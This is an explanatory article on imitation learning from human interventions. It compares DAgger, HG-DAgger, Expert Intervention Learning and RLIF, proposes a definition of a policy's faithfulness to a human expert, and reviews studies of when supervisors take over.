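# Faithfulness to the human expert in imitation learning from interventions: what it means and how to measure it

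## How a policy learns from a person who takes over

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from examples of a person acting. Engineers use it when a behaviour is easier to show than to specify, such as steering a car or folding a shirt. In one form, learning from interventions, the person first gives a demonstration, then watches the half-trained system work, takes the controls when it goes wrong and hands them back when the trouble is over. Engineers then train the system further on the record of what happened.

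The person is called the expert, or the supervisor where only the watching and taking over matter. The system being trained is the learner. It is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy can closely reproduce the recorded actions and still fail to do what the expert was trying to convey, and it can also depart from them in ways the expert would not mind. Researchers have no standard answer to when such a policy counts as faithful to the expert. Much of the difficulty comes from how the recorded actions are collected.

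### Cloning, and why the learner drifts

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. The expert performs the task while a computer records each situation and the action the expert took in it. A standard supervised-learning program then fits a policy to those pairs, much as it would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. This kind of learning relies on later cases resembling the training cases, which is often a fair assumption for photographs but fails for a policy that acts, because every action changes the situations the policy meets next. A car that steers a little wide ends up nearer the kerb than the expert ever drove, where the training data contain no examples, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the run.

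Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed the effect in a racing game. A human player steered a kart around a track that floats in space, so a serious error ends in a fall, and a simple linear controller learned from the player's joystick positions. Training on more of the player's laps did not reduce the controller's falls. A good player's laps look nearly alike and contain almost no examples of recovering from the edge of the track. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the learner often stayed stuck when it was right up against one.

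### Labels from someone who is not driving

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the result, as before. In the next round, the learner acts, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the learner reaches. The learner then trains again on all the pairs collected so far, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the engineers keep whichever version did best on a validation test. In the racing game, the kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

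The method has an optional mixing rule. At each time step, the system executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β. β usually starts at 1 and shrinks from round to round, so the expert doesn't have to label the many useless situations that a bad early learner would reach. When β is zero, the learner controls every step and the expert only labels them.

A planning program can do that without difficulty, but it is harder for people, because a person who steers relies on seeing what the steering does. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. With one method, each student gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. With the other, each gave 20 demonstrations, then watched half-speed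 videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts and marked with a mouse what it should have done. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with the second method.

The robot's clumsy attempts also led it into situations that were harder to learn from, so the gap alone does not show that the labels were bad. Laskey and colleagues therefore checked the labels more directly. Five of the students drove the robot through five demonstrations each and then tried to reproduce their own controls in the labelling interface. The correlation between a student's original controls and the same student's later labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement, where 1 would be a perfect match. Five people is a small group, but the mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants a policy to be faithful to the person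 who labelled its data. Laskey and colleagues concluded that this way of collecting data "can lose the intent of the human supervisor".

Letting the person control the system some of the time may not help. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that DAgger makes a weighted random choice at each step about whether the human or the learner has control. A driver whose steering takes effect only on some steps experiences something like lag, and people respond to lag by changing how they steer, often by overcorrecting. Pilots can make an aircraft oscillate this way. In the paper's driving simulation, policies trained with DAgger became less stable in later rounds, as β fell and the learner had control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag was the cause, but they did not test this separately.

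### HG-DAgger: the person decides when

An alternative, Human-Gated DAgger, gives the expert uninterrupted control for as long as the expert wants it. Its test case was a real car weaving between simulated stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, with a safety driver on board.

Training starts with cloning on 10,000 recorded actions. Then the learner drives while the expert watches. When the expert considers the car's state unsafe, the expert takes over by turning an auxiliary steering wheel, guides the car back to safety, and presses a button to return control. Each period of expert control is an intervention, and each action the expert performs during it is a correction.

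Kelly and colleagues write the decision to take over as a gate, g(x), where x is the full state of the car and its surroundings. They suppose that the expert has in mind a permitted set of states. The gate is 0 for a state inside the permitted set and 1 for a state outside it. With π_H for the human's policy and π_N for the current learner, the behaviour of the combined system at time t is

π(x_t) = g(x_t) · π_H(x_t) + (1 − g(x_t)) · π_N(o_t)

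Because g is always either 0 or 1, only one of the formula's two terms remains at each step, so the formula switches between the two drivers rather than blending them.

The program records data only while g is 1, storing the learner's observation together with the expert's action. After a round of driving, it adds the new pairs to the old ones, retrains the learner on all of them, and starts another round. Kelly and colleagues ran five rounds and collected 2,000 new expert actions in each except the last, which yielded fewer because the learner by then got into trouble too rarely. In tests on the real car, the final policy hit nothing, stayed on the road, and steered more like the human driver than the DAgger policy did. The tests used only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues caution against giving the result much statistical weight.

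The human's policy takes the full state x, while the learner's takes an observation o, and this difference matters a good deal for faithfulness. In the driving task the observation was seven numbers: the car's distance from the middle of the road, its heading and speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. The driver, however, could see the road. If the driver chose a path with an obstacle beyond the first in mind, the seven numbers did not include the reason for that choice. Two sensible corrections could then give the learner conflicting actions for the same observation, and further training on the same observations would not resolve the conflict.

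HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the robot the whole time, and Kelly and colleagues rule the method out for tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, add that the arrangement scales badly when a few people oversee many robots. Their system makes the robot ask for help when a situation is unlike its training data or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. The gate is then a software rule that anyone can read. But a takeover under such a rule is evidence of what the software flagged, and much weaker evidence of what the person would have objected to.

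### Where this training is in use

Takeovers are now a common way to improve robots after their initial training. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used takeovers to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, on one navigation task and one person-following task, in about 15 minutes of supervised practice.

Most recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Engineers pre-train them on thousands of hours of robot data and then fine-tune them for a specific job. At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025, *π*0.6*) combined human-gated takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving a score for the outcome, and ran the resulting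 robot for 13 hours making espresso. They report that intervening disrupts the run, that even skilled operators cannot keep the quality of their corrections constant, and that corrections do little for finer qualities such as speed.

In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the HG-DAgger procedure to a model with 6.6 billion parameters that folds laundry. Their operators stepped in when the robot was in an "unsafe, unstable, or clearly suboptimal state", which is broader than Kelly's safety criterion. The model completed 92.5% of its folding trials, against 76.3% for a rival model, but the two also differed in design and pre-training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the corrections. In their equations, the human's action depends on the robot's observation, which consists of the same three camera views, instruction and joint readings that the model receives. The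 equations therefore leave out the information gap, which presumably remained in practice unless the operators used only the robot's inputs.

Some researchers collect corrections but don't want the robot to simply copy them. *BEE* (2026), another system for fine-tuning such models, uses corrections to estimate where the human is consistent. It keeps the policy close to the human there and lets it deviate elsewhere.

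### What the log contains and what it lacks

All these methods start from a log of interventions. In the system of Peng and colleagues, the program adds an entry every fifth of a second. Each entry records the situation, the action the learner proposed, the action the human took, whether the human was in control, and the situation that came next. The field for the human's action is empty when nobody intervenes. HG-DAgger's training set contains only observations and corrections. Amin and colleagues can keep the entire run, including the stretches when the robot acted on its own.

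The first gap in the log is what the expert would have done while the learner was driving. DAgger would have filled it with labels from someone who was not steering. HG-DAgger accepts fewer labels in exchange for better ones, and it gets them mostly from moments when things were already going wrong.

The expert's reasons are also missing from the log. A correction to the left is recorded as the same number whether the driver was avoiding a pothole or likes that side of the road. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) pairs every physical correction with a command in plain language, but a fixed rule generates the command from the direction in which the arm moved, so it gives no information about the supervisor's reasons.

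The log records whether the expert took over at each state that came up, but it doesn't record the gate, the rule the expert used to decide. Kelly and colleagues tried to recover part of this rule. Their learner was a group of neural networks, and they used disagreement among the networks as a measure of the learner's uncertainty. They recorded the uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of those values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above the threshold as when it started from states below it. The threshold is useful for predicting bad driving, but it is less informative about the gate, because a state can be risky for the learner without being one in which this particular driver would have taken over.

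The gate may depend on recent history as well as the present state. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, model both the decision to take over and the correction itself as dependent on the last stretch of the run, so the same state can lead to a takeover on one occasion and not on another. They also found that supervisors' corrections differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, although both usually succeeded. Their explanation is that a task often has several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and that the supervisor, who cannot see the robot's whole policy, may correct the robot towards a different solution.

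### A car and a parked vehicle

A simple invented example shows the problem. A car approaches a parked vehicle that blocks the middle of the road, with room to pass on either side. Steering ranges from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and the car clears the vehicle only if it steers by at least 0.8 in either direction. In 100 logged passes, the expert steered −1 in 70 and +1 in 30. The learner's observation was identical every time, and the log doesn't record why the expert chose each side.

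Four learners come out of training:

| Learner | What it does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | steers −0.4 every time | hits the parked vehicle |
| B | keeps straight and brakes | stops before the vehicle and does not pass |
| C | steers −1 every time | passes on the left |
| D | steers −1 with probability 0.7 and +1 with probability 0.3 | passes on the left or the right |

A is the result of a very common training method. The average of the expert's 100 steering values is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.4. If a policy must output a single number and its training penalises the squared distance from the recorded actions, it will learn that average, even though the expert never steered −0.4. C has learned only the expert's more frequent choice. D chooses between left and right at random in the expert's proportions, so on any given approach it may go left where the expert went right.

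## Deciding what the policy should be faithful to

Learners C and D both get past the parked vehicle. Whether C or D is closer to the driver depends on what the engineers wanted to reproduce, and they can't determine that from the log.

### Actions, states and effects

Robotics researchers faced this question more than twenty years ago, when they tried to make robots imitate people and machines with different bodies. A robot arm can't repeat a human movement exactly, so someone has to decide which parts of the movement matter. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2001), in *Like Me?*, argued that an imitation succeeds or fails only relative to chosen criteria. They expressed these criteria as metrics that measure the difference between two behaviours, so the same attempt can succeed under one metric and fail under another.

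Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, separated three things an imitator might copy: the demonstrator's actions, the states the demonstrator passes through, and the effects on the world. Their example is a robot that learns to paint walls by watching a house painter. The robot could repeat each of the painter's brush strokes, or it could throw a bucket of paint at the wall as long as the wall ended up evenly covered and the windows and carpet stayed clean.

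The experiments used a chessboard, where one piece tries to follow the path of another. If a queen moves three squares east, a rook can do the same, but a bishop can only reach an adjacent square because the target square is the wrong colour. The level of detail also matters. An imitator might match only the queen's final square, every square where the queen stopped, or every square it crossed, and the resulting paths can look very different.

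*Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms* reports a later experiment by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues. They recorded a person rearranging three coloured blocks on a table and had simulated robots reproduce the result from a different starting layout. A robot could move a block by the same distance and direction as the person did, to the same spot on the table, or into the same position relative to the other blocks. One movement can do all three if the blocks start in the same places and the robot moves them in the same order, but not if they start elsewhere. The researchers hand-picked the metrics for judging a match and accepted that there might be no uniquely correct choice.

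The mismatch between bodies mostly disappears in learning from interventions, because the expert steers the same car as the learner. We still have to choose what the policy should copy. This choice is easy to overlook because, as with the blocks, a policy tested only under the conditions of the demonstration may get the same result whichever of several targets we judge it against. Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2010) sorted robot imitation in a similar way, into copying movements, copying effects and acting towards an inferred goal. The goal is the hardest of these to determine.

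### Five possible targets

Let π be the learner's policy and π_E the expert's. A policy's occupancy is how often it visits each state-action pair when it runs by itself. The learner's occupancy is d_π and the expert's is d_E. "Mean over s ~ d_E" means an average over states, weighted by how often the expert visits them. D is any measure of how much two policies' choices differ in the same state.

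The most literal target is the set of logged actions. With n recorded pairs of an observation o_i and an action a_i, the learner should minimise

(1/n) · sum over i of D(π(o_i), a_i)

Anyone with the log can compute this score without a theory of what the expert had in mind. But the log is only a sample of what the expert does, and it often overrepresents moments of trouble. The score can also rank the wrong policy best. In the parked-vehicle example, with squared distance as the measure D, learner A crashes but gets the best score, 0.84, against 1.2 for learner C and 1.68 for learner D (lower is better).

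A less literal target is the expert's pattern of behaviour, meaning how likely the expert is to choose each action in each situation. Over the situations that the expert meets, the quantity to minimise is

mean over s ~ d_E of D(π(s), π_E(s))

This is a natural choice if the purpose is to describe how the expert does the job, and ordinary demonstrations supply the data. But as the racing kart showed, a policy can score well by this standard without having learned what to do at the edge of the track.

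Engineers can keep the same pattern as the target and change the situations to those that the learner meets:

mean over s ~ d_π of D(π(s), π_E(s))

DAgger aims for faithfulness in the situations the policy itself reaches, which has the advantage of judging the policy where it will actually operate. However, this standard depends on what the expert would do in situations the expert may never reach, and a person may not have a settled answer. The students in the experiment by Laskey and colleagues couldn't closely reproduce even their own controls. Comparing two learners this way can also mislead, because each learner's own behaviour decides which situations go into its average, so a cautious learner that stays in easy situations is judged only on those.

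The expert's standard of acceptability is a looser target. Suppose that the expert has in mind a good-enough region G, the combinations of state and action in which they would let the learner carry on. The learner should then minimise

mean over s ~ d_π of 1[(s, π(s)) is outside G]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This suits tasks with several good solutions, since the learner doesn't lose marks for a harmless difference. It also makes use of the long stretches in which the expert does nothing. On the other hand, the region depends on how patient and alert the expert is, and a policy can sometimes avoid takeovers without doing the task.

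Finally, the target might be the expert's goal. Let R be a reward function, which gives every combination of state and action a score according to what the expert wants, and let V_R(π) be the total score that π can expect to collect. The learner should minimise its regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy π*:

V_R(π*) − V_R(π)

A goal carries over to new situations better than a list of actions does, and a learner that pursues it can outperform the expert. But nobody can observe R, so an engineer has to rely on the expert's description of it or infer it from the expert's behaviour, and inferring it is harder than it seems.

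### Staying where the expert is content

In *Learning from Interventions* and a later, longer paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues defend the expert's standard as the target. Their argument is partly practical. To learn the best action everywhere, a learner would need to ask the expert everywhere, but it can ask much less if it only has to be good enough. They also think a good-enough policy is usually what people want. When a car or a robot arm can do a job in several ways, the user often doesn't care which one it picks.

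They assume that the expert leaves the learner alone while it is in G, even if the expert would have acted differently. As soon as the learner leaves G, the expert takes over and brings it back. The learner's objective has two parts:

mean over s ~ d_π of 1[(s, π(s)) is outside G] + λ · mean over s ~ d^I_π of 1[π(s) ≠ π_E(s)]

The first part is the acceptability target. In the second part, d^I_π covers the states the expert passes through after this particular learner has left G, and in those states the learner should do as the expert did. λ sets the balance between the two parts and was 1 in the driving experiments.

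Since G exists only in the expert's head, the method has to reconstruct it from the timing of takeovers. It sorts the log into three categories:

- Good-enough pairs are the learner's states and actions from the part of the run well before a takeover.
- Bad pairs come from the last stretch before the takeover, which in the experiments was the final 15 steps, or about three metres of driving. The engineers can add the first moments of the expert's recovery if the car was still in trouble then.
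- Intervention pairs are all the states and actions recorded while the expert had control.

The categories can overlap because a recovery may begin with a sensible action in a bad state. The learner trains a function that assigns a cost to each state-action pair. Good-enough pairs should have costs below a fixed threshold, and bad pairs should have costs above it. In each intervention state, the expert's action should have a lower cost than any alternative. When the learner drives, it picks the action with the lowest cost.

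Spencer and colleagues argue that HG-DAgger, which learns from the corrections alone, can fail to learn to avoid the situations that call for them. In their counterexample, the learner can go left or right at a fork. Going left always leads to a state where the expert takes over and demonstrates what to do next, while going right never requires the expert to step in. A learner trained only on the corrections can reproduce every one of them perfectly and still go left every time. The example leaves out the ordinary demonstrations with which HG-DAgger begins, which might have shown the learner to go right, but it does prove that a policy can agree perfectly with the corrections and still need one on every run.

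The real-world test used a one-tenth-scale car on a sharp right turn. A human expert was told to intervene as consistently as possible for collisions and jerky steering. Cloning never learned to avoid collisions, even after 24 demonstrations. HG-DAgger learned to avoid them with 223 expert actions and Expert Intervention Learning with 311, but the HG-DAgger policy weaved. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human.

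In the same experiment, the human driver kept an average of 0.675 metres from obstacles, while the car trained by Expert Intervention Learning kept 0.396. By this measure the car copied the person's driving poorly, but it may still have matched what the person would tolerate, because the expert was not instructed to object to low clearance. Calling the car faithful to the expert would be misleading here without specifying whether that means faithful to how the expert drives or to what the expert would tolerate.

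The approach depends heavily on the expert having one stable standard. In simulations with a program as the expert, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily it took over. An overly strict expert had to supply many more actions, and an overly lenient one gave the learner too little correction to learn from. They then tried a suboptimal and inconsistent expert, a neural network trained on a car-racing game. It often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some bad states were labelled good and some good ones bad. With this expert, both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

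Spencer and colleagues think this result is a good indication of how a novice human would affect the system. They may be right, but a network's inconsistencies need not resemble those of a tired or distracted person. The result still reveals a problem with the target itself. If the expert accepts a situation one day and rejects it the next, the learner has no single region G to stay in, and so no definite target to be faithful to.

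### Doing better than the expert

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) start from the opposite worry in *RLIF*, that the expert may not be worth copying. People can often see that something is going wrong without being able to fix it well. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the decision to intervene is useful, but the braking is a poor example of how to drive. The car should learn to avoid such situations, which it won't learn by copying the emergency stop.

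Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF) penalizes the learner when the expert takes over. The step just before each takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total reward, using all the recorded data, including the learner's own driving and the expert's corrections. The learner is not explicitly trained to imitate those corrections.

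For this to work, takeovers have to follow bad actions more often than good ones. Luo and colleagues formalise this by splitting the expert in two. One half acts, using a policy π_E that may be very poor. The other half judges, using a value function Q_ref(s, a), an estimate of how well things will turn out after action a in state s. The probability of a takeover is

β if Q_ref(s, π_E(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

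The expert usually steps in when they judge their own action to be better than the learner's by more than a margin δ. In the simulations, β was about 0.95, so the simulated expert rarely went against its own judgment.

Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee under these assumptions, with the further condition that the expert's own driving would not have provoked a takeover. Let V* be the best achievable score on the real task, V_E the score of the expert's policy, V_ref the score of the policy behind the judgements, and V the score of a policy that has fully optimised the intervention reward. Then

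V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_E) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the two reference policies, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only V* − V_E in place of the minimum. Apart from the last term, RLIF's learner should therefore be about as good as the better of two policies, the one the expert acts by and the one the expert judges the learner by. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. That doesn't quite follow, because ε is the larger of two disagreement rates in RLIF's bound and a single rate in DAgger's, but the difference hardly matters if the margin δ is small.

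In one simulated task, a two-legged figure had to learn to walk, with scores scaled so that 100 matches a reference expert. When the intervening expert scored only about 20, RLIF's policy reached 103 and HG-DAgger's reached 12. When the same expert intervened at random moments, RLIF's policy reached 19, so most of its gain in this task came from the timing of the interventions. On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of trials.

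However, the walking result came from an expert that acted at a level of 20 and judged at a level of about 110. When Luo and colleagues kept the same acting policy but used weaker judges, the score fell to 67 with a value function from a level-60 policy and to 34 with one from a level-10 policy. In the headline result, the learner did far better than the acting policy because a much stronger policy's value function determined when the expert took over. Human experts plausibly judge better than they act, but how much better will vary with the task, and the robot experiments didn't measure it. Reinforcement learning from takeovers has since spread to much larger models, such as the one controlling the espresso-making robot of Amin and colleagues, and how much better the expert judges than acts is an open question there too.

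Spencer's and Luo's training objectives are more alike than they first seem, since without its second part, the objective in Expert Intervention Learning also reduces to avoiding takeovers. But they interpret takeovers differently. For Spencer, takeovers mark the limit of what the expert accepts, and a policy succeeds if it stays within that limit. Luo treats them as a noisy signal of the true task reward and measures the policy against the best possible performance. Whether Luo's interpretation is justified depends on how well the expert's takeovers track the goal of the task.

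### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal the goal

If engineers could work out the goal from the log, they could skip much of this argument and train for it directly. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observations alone aren't enough to do this when the person observed might be making mistakes.

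Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function, R, is what the person wants. The planner, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more data would add nothing.

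Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. Three explanations always fit the observed behavior perfectly. The person may want nothing in particular and behave this way regardless, may want to perform exactly the actions they perform, or may want the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it. Under the third explanation, the driver at the parked vehicle wants to avoid passing but fails every time.

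No one would believe this about a driver, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Each of the three absurd explanations requires little more than a description of the policy, which any explanation has to contain. A sensible account of human goals and biases is longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner in that account adds only a few symbols, so the opposite goal is nearly as simple as the right one. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

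If the expert always acted optimally, an observer who watched them in enough different environments could identify their goal, apart from harmless differences such as the unit of measurement. But when the expert makes mistakes, the observer can interpret any new observation as either evidence about the goal or another mistake.

What restores an answer is an assumption about how the person's actions relate to their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they stress that observation can't supply them. The most common is noisy rationality, under which a person chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. For the 70 left turns and 30 right turns, this gives

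0.7 / 0.3 = exp(b · (v_left − v_right))

where v stands for the value of each side to the driver and b for how reliably the driver picks the better one. Taking logarithms, b · (v_left − v_right) is about 0.85. If b is 1, the driver values the left side by 0.85 units more, and if b is 10, by only 0.085. In either case the best policy for the inferred goal is always to go left, as learner C does. Yet the driver may have had no preference at all and may have gone right whenever a cyclist was on the left. The assumption has treated 30 sensible decisions as noise.

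Noisy rationality also fails when people err in a consistent direction, because the observer mistakes a repeated error for a preference. Researchers can instead model particular biases, such as shortsighted planning, and infer them together with the goal, but then they have to know which biases to look for.

The theorem also applies to takeovers, because deciding to intervene is itself behaviour. Both methods above get round it by adding a normative assumption. Spencer and colleagues assume that the expert approves when they don't intervene, and Luo and colleagues assume that the expert usually objects to the worse action. These assumptions are sensible and much weaker than assuming that the expert always acts well, but each can be false of a particular person. A supervisor might let a bad action continue because they didn't notice it, or because taking over seemed more dangerous than waiting.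 Engineers can also ask the expert to state the goal, which replaces a guess about the planner with the assumption that the expert knows what they want and describes it accurately. That assumption is usually easier to defend for a task like passing a parked vehicle safely.

### Should a faithful policy copy the expert's mistakes?

Suppose the driver clips the kerb on two of every hundred passes. A policy that exactly reproduces the driver's pattern of behaviour will clip it equally often. A traffic engineer who uses simulated drivers to test a new junction needs them to make human errors, because drivers who never erred would make the junction look safer than it is. But hardly anyone would want those errors in a policy that will do the actual driving.

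Copying an expert's mistakes can leave a policy worse off than training it without corrections. In Luo and colleagues' walking task, cloning with no interventions scored 44, while HG-DAgger with the weakest expert scored 12. Spencer and colleagues describe a milder problem. They attribute their HG-DAgger car's weaving to the expert's recoveries, which were jerky, as recoveries usually are, and made up most of the car's training data.

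The argument for keeping the expert's mistakes in the data is that removing them requires someone else to decide what counts as a mistake. A swerve around a pothole looks like an error to an engineer whose data don't show the pothole. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument extends this problem to all actions, since an action is a mistake only relative to a goal. An engineer who deletes the bad passes from the log has therefore already chosen a goal for the expert. That choice may be right, but the cleaned log no longer gives independent evidence for it.

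A reasonable test of whether a policy should copy something the expert does is whether the expert would take over on seeing the learner do it. A driver who clips the kerb would probably object if the car did the same, so a policy can leave out that slip and remain faithful to the driver's standard. It should keep a habit that the driver stands by, such as slowing early for junctions. *Faithful Dynamic Imitation Learning from Human Intervention with Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Ling, Gan and colleagues, 2025) makes a roughly similar distinction, treating delayed takeovers as imperfections in the data and the human expert's policy as the thing to match.

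The test doesn't work for errors that the expert fails to recognise. A driver who follows other cars too closely, and thinks it safe, won't correct a learner that does the same. That learner is faithful to the driver's standard but dangerous. Engineers in that position need a different expert or a different target. Redefining faithfulness to exclude the error would hide the problem, because "faithful" would then just mean "good".

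### A definition

The following definition is a proposal and not an established one. A policy is faithful to an expert if it reproduces a stated target of that expert, over stated situations and within a stated tolerance. In symbols, for a target T, an expert E and a set of situations S,

distance_T(π, E, S) ≤ tolerance

where distance_T is a measure suited to the target, such as the share of time spent outside the good-enough region.

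A claim of faithfulness is ambiguous if it leaves out any of the four terms. The expert has to be a particular person or group because people differ, and in RLIF the one who acts and the one who judges can differ widely. The target can be the logged actions, the pattern of behaviour, the standard of acceptability or the goal. The situations can be those in the demonstrations, those the learner reaches by itself, or a planned set of tests. The tolerance is the largest distance that still counts as faithful. It needs care with rare events, because a 2% tolerance that lets a policy drop the driver's two clipped kerbs would also let it drop an emergency stop that the driver makes twice in a hundred trips.

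Faithfulness to the expert differs from two other uses of the term. A causal graph is faithful if its structure accounts for every statistical independence in the data, and an explanation is faithful if it reflects how a model reached its output.

For learners C and D, the expert is the driver and the situations are the 100 logged approaches to the parked vehicle. The table shows each learner's distance from three possible targets, where zero is a perfect match.

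| Target | Distance | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of passing safely | share of approaches without a safe pass | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern of behaviour | gap between the learner's and the driver's probability of going left | 0.30 | 0 |
| Logged actions | share of approaches on which the learner takes the other side | 0.30 | 0.42 |

C and D are equally faithful to the goal of passing safely. With a tolerance of 0.05, only D is faithful to the driver's pattern. Yet D picks the driver's actual side less often than C does, because D's choices are random and the driver's may not have been. On average, D goes left when the driver went right on 21 of the 100 approaches, and right when the driver went left on another 21. If the driver had a reason for each choice, such as a cyclist on one side, neither learner has captured it, and the definition of passing "safely" would have to include the cyclist before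 either learner could be given a zero in the first row.

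## Reading an intervention log: when people take over and what their corrections show

Steering values alone don't show why the driver chose one side of the parked vehicle, but an intervention log also records when the expert took over and when they left the learner alone. Records of people supervising cars, robots and software don't justify treating every takeover as a judgment that the learner's last action was bad, or every stretch without one as approval.

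### Takeovers that aren't complaints

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads, in cars with assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches. In 9,863 of them (60%), the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for a light or a sign. These takeovers show where the driver wanted to do something other than stay in lane, but they are little evidence of how well the system was keeping the lane. If engineers treated them all as complaints, they would train a policy as though it had driven badly before every junction where the driver turned off. A few takeovers may not be the driver's decision, because an assistance system can also switch itself off, which appears in the log as the same change to manual control.

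People who supervise software agents have a similar mix of reasons for taking over. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each completed 20 web tasks with an AI agent that operates a browser. The participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to free an agent that was stuck in a loop, and to deal with menus or captchas that the agent couldn't handle. They also sometimes took over before a risky step to prevent a mistake.

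Some participants hadn't told the agent everything they wanted. When they asked it to buy toothpaste, for example, they might mention the brand only after seeing it start to choose the wrong one. The takeover then shows a preference that the agent couldn't have known, and possibly one that the person hadn't thought about until then.

When a log records a takeover without a reason, the safest inference is that the person preferred to have control at that moment. To infer more, an engineer needs to know why the person took over, or at least what usually prompts takeovers.

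### Lost progress rather than a single bad action

RLIF makes the common assumption that experts take over in response to an action that is worse than their own. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with eight participants experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks that involved lifting, placing or fitting objects. The study produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps.

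To judge what was going on at each step, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task, together with a value function V*(s). This estimates how near the state s is to success, with 1 at the goal and lower values further away. They first compared the robot's action with the reference policy's action in the same state. The gap in value was nearly the same at moments when people took over as at moments when they didn't, so a single poor action did not explain the takeovers. Progress over the last k steps explained them better:

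V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

Takeovers tended to follow periods when this quantity was flat or negative. The participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), who supervised a robot while doing a second task, described similar cues. They mostly stepped in when the robot stopped, slowed down or returned to areas it had already explored.

Recent history also matters in driving, though apparently less. Wang and Zhou found that drivers were more likely to take over when, over the previous second, the car had closed in on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking would have. But adding this measure to a statistical model that already used the current speeds and distances improved its predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

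According to the robot study's appendix, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making insufficient progress. If they were told to do this, the study's main finding partly reflects the researchers' instructions.

From these data, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model of the expert's gate. The probability of a takeover is

α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

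They searched for the window k and threshold δ that best predicted the participants' takeovers and found values of nine steps and −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the fitted rule responds to a clear loss of progress rather than a mere pause. They set α to 0.599 and β to 0.377, so the simulated supervisor also steps in fairly often when no progress has been lost.

On held-out data, the model identified 61% of the human takeovers, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were actual takeovers. A rule based only on the quality of the current action did worse, identifying 45% with 11% of its flags correct, and random guessing at the human rate was right about 8% of the time. People therefore do tend to take over when progress is lost, but this tendency is a poor basis for explaining any particular takeover.

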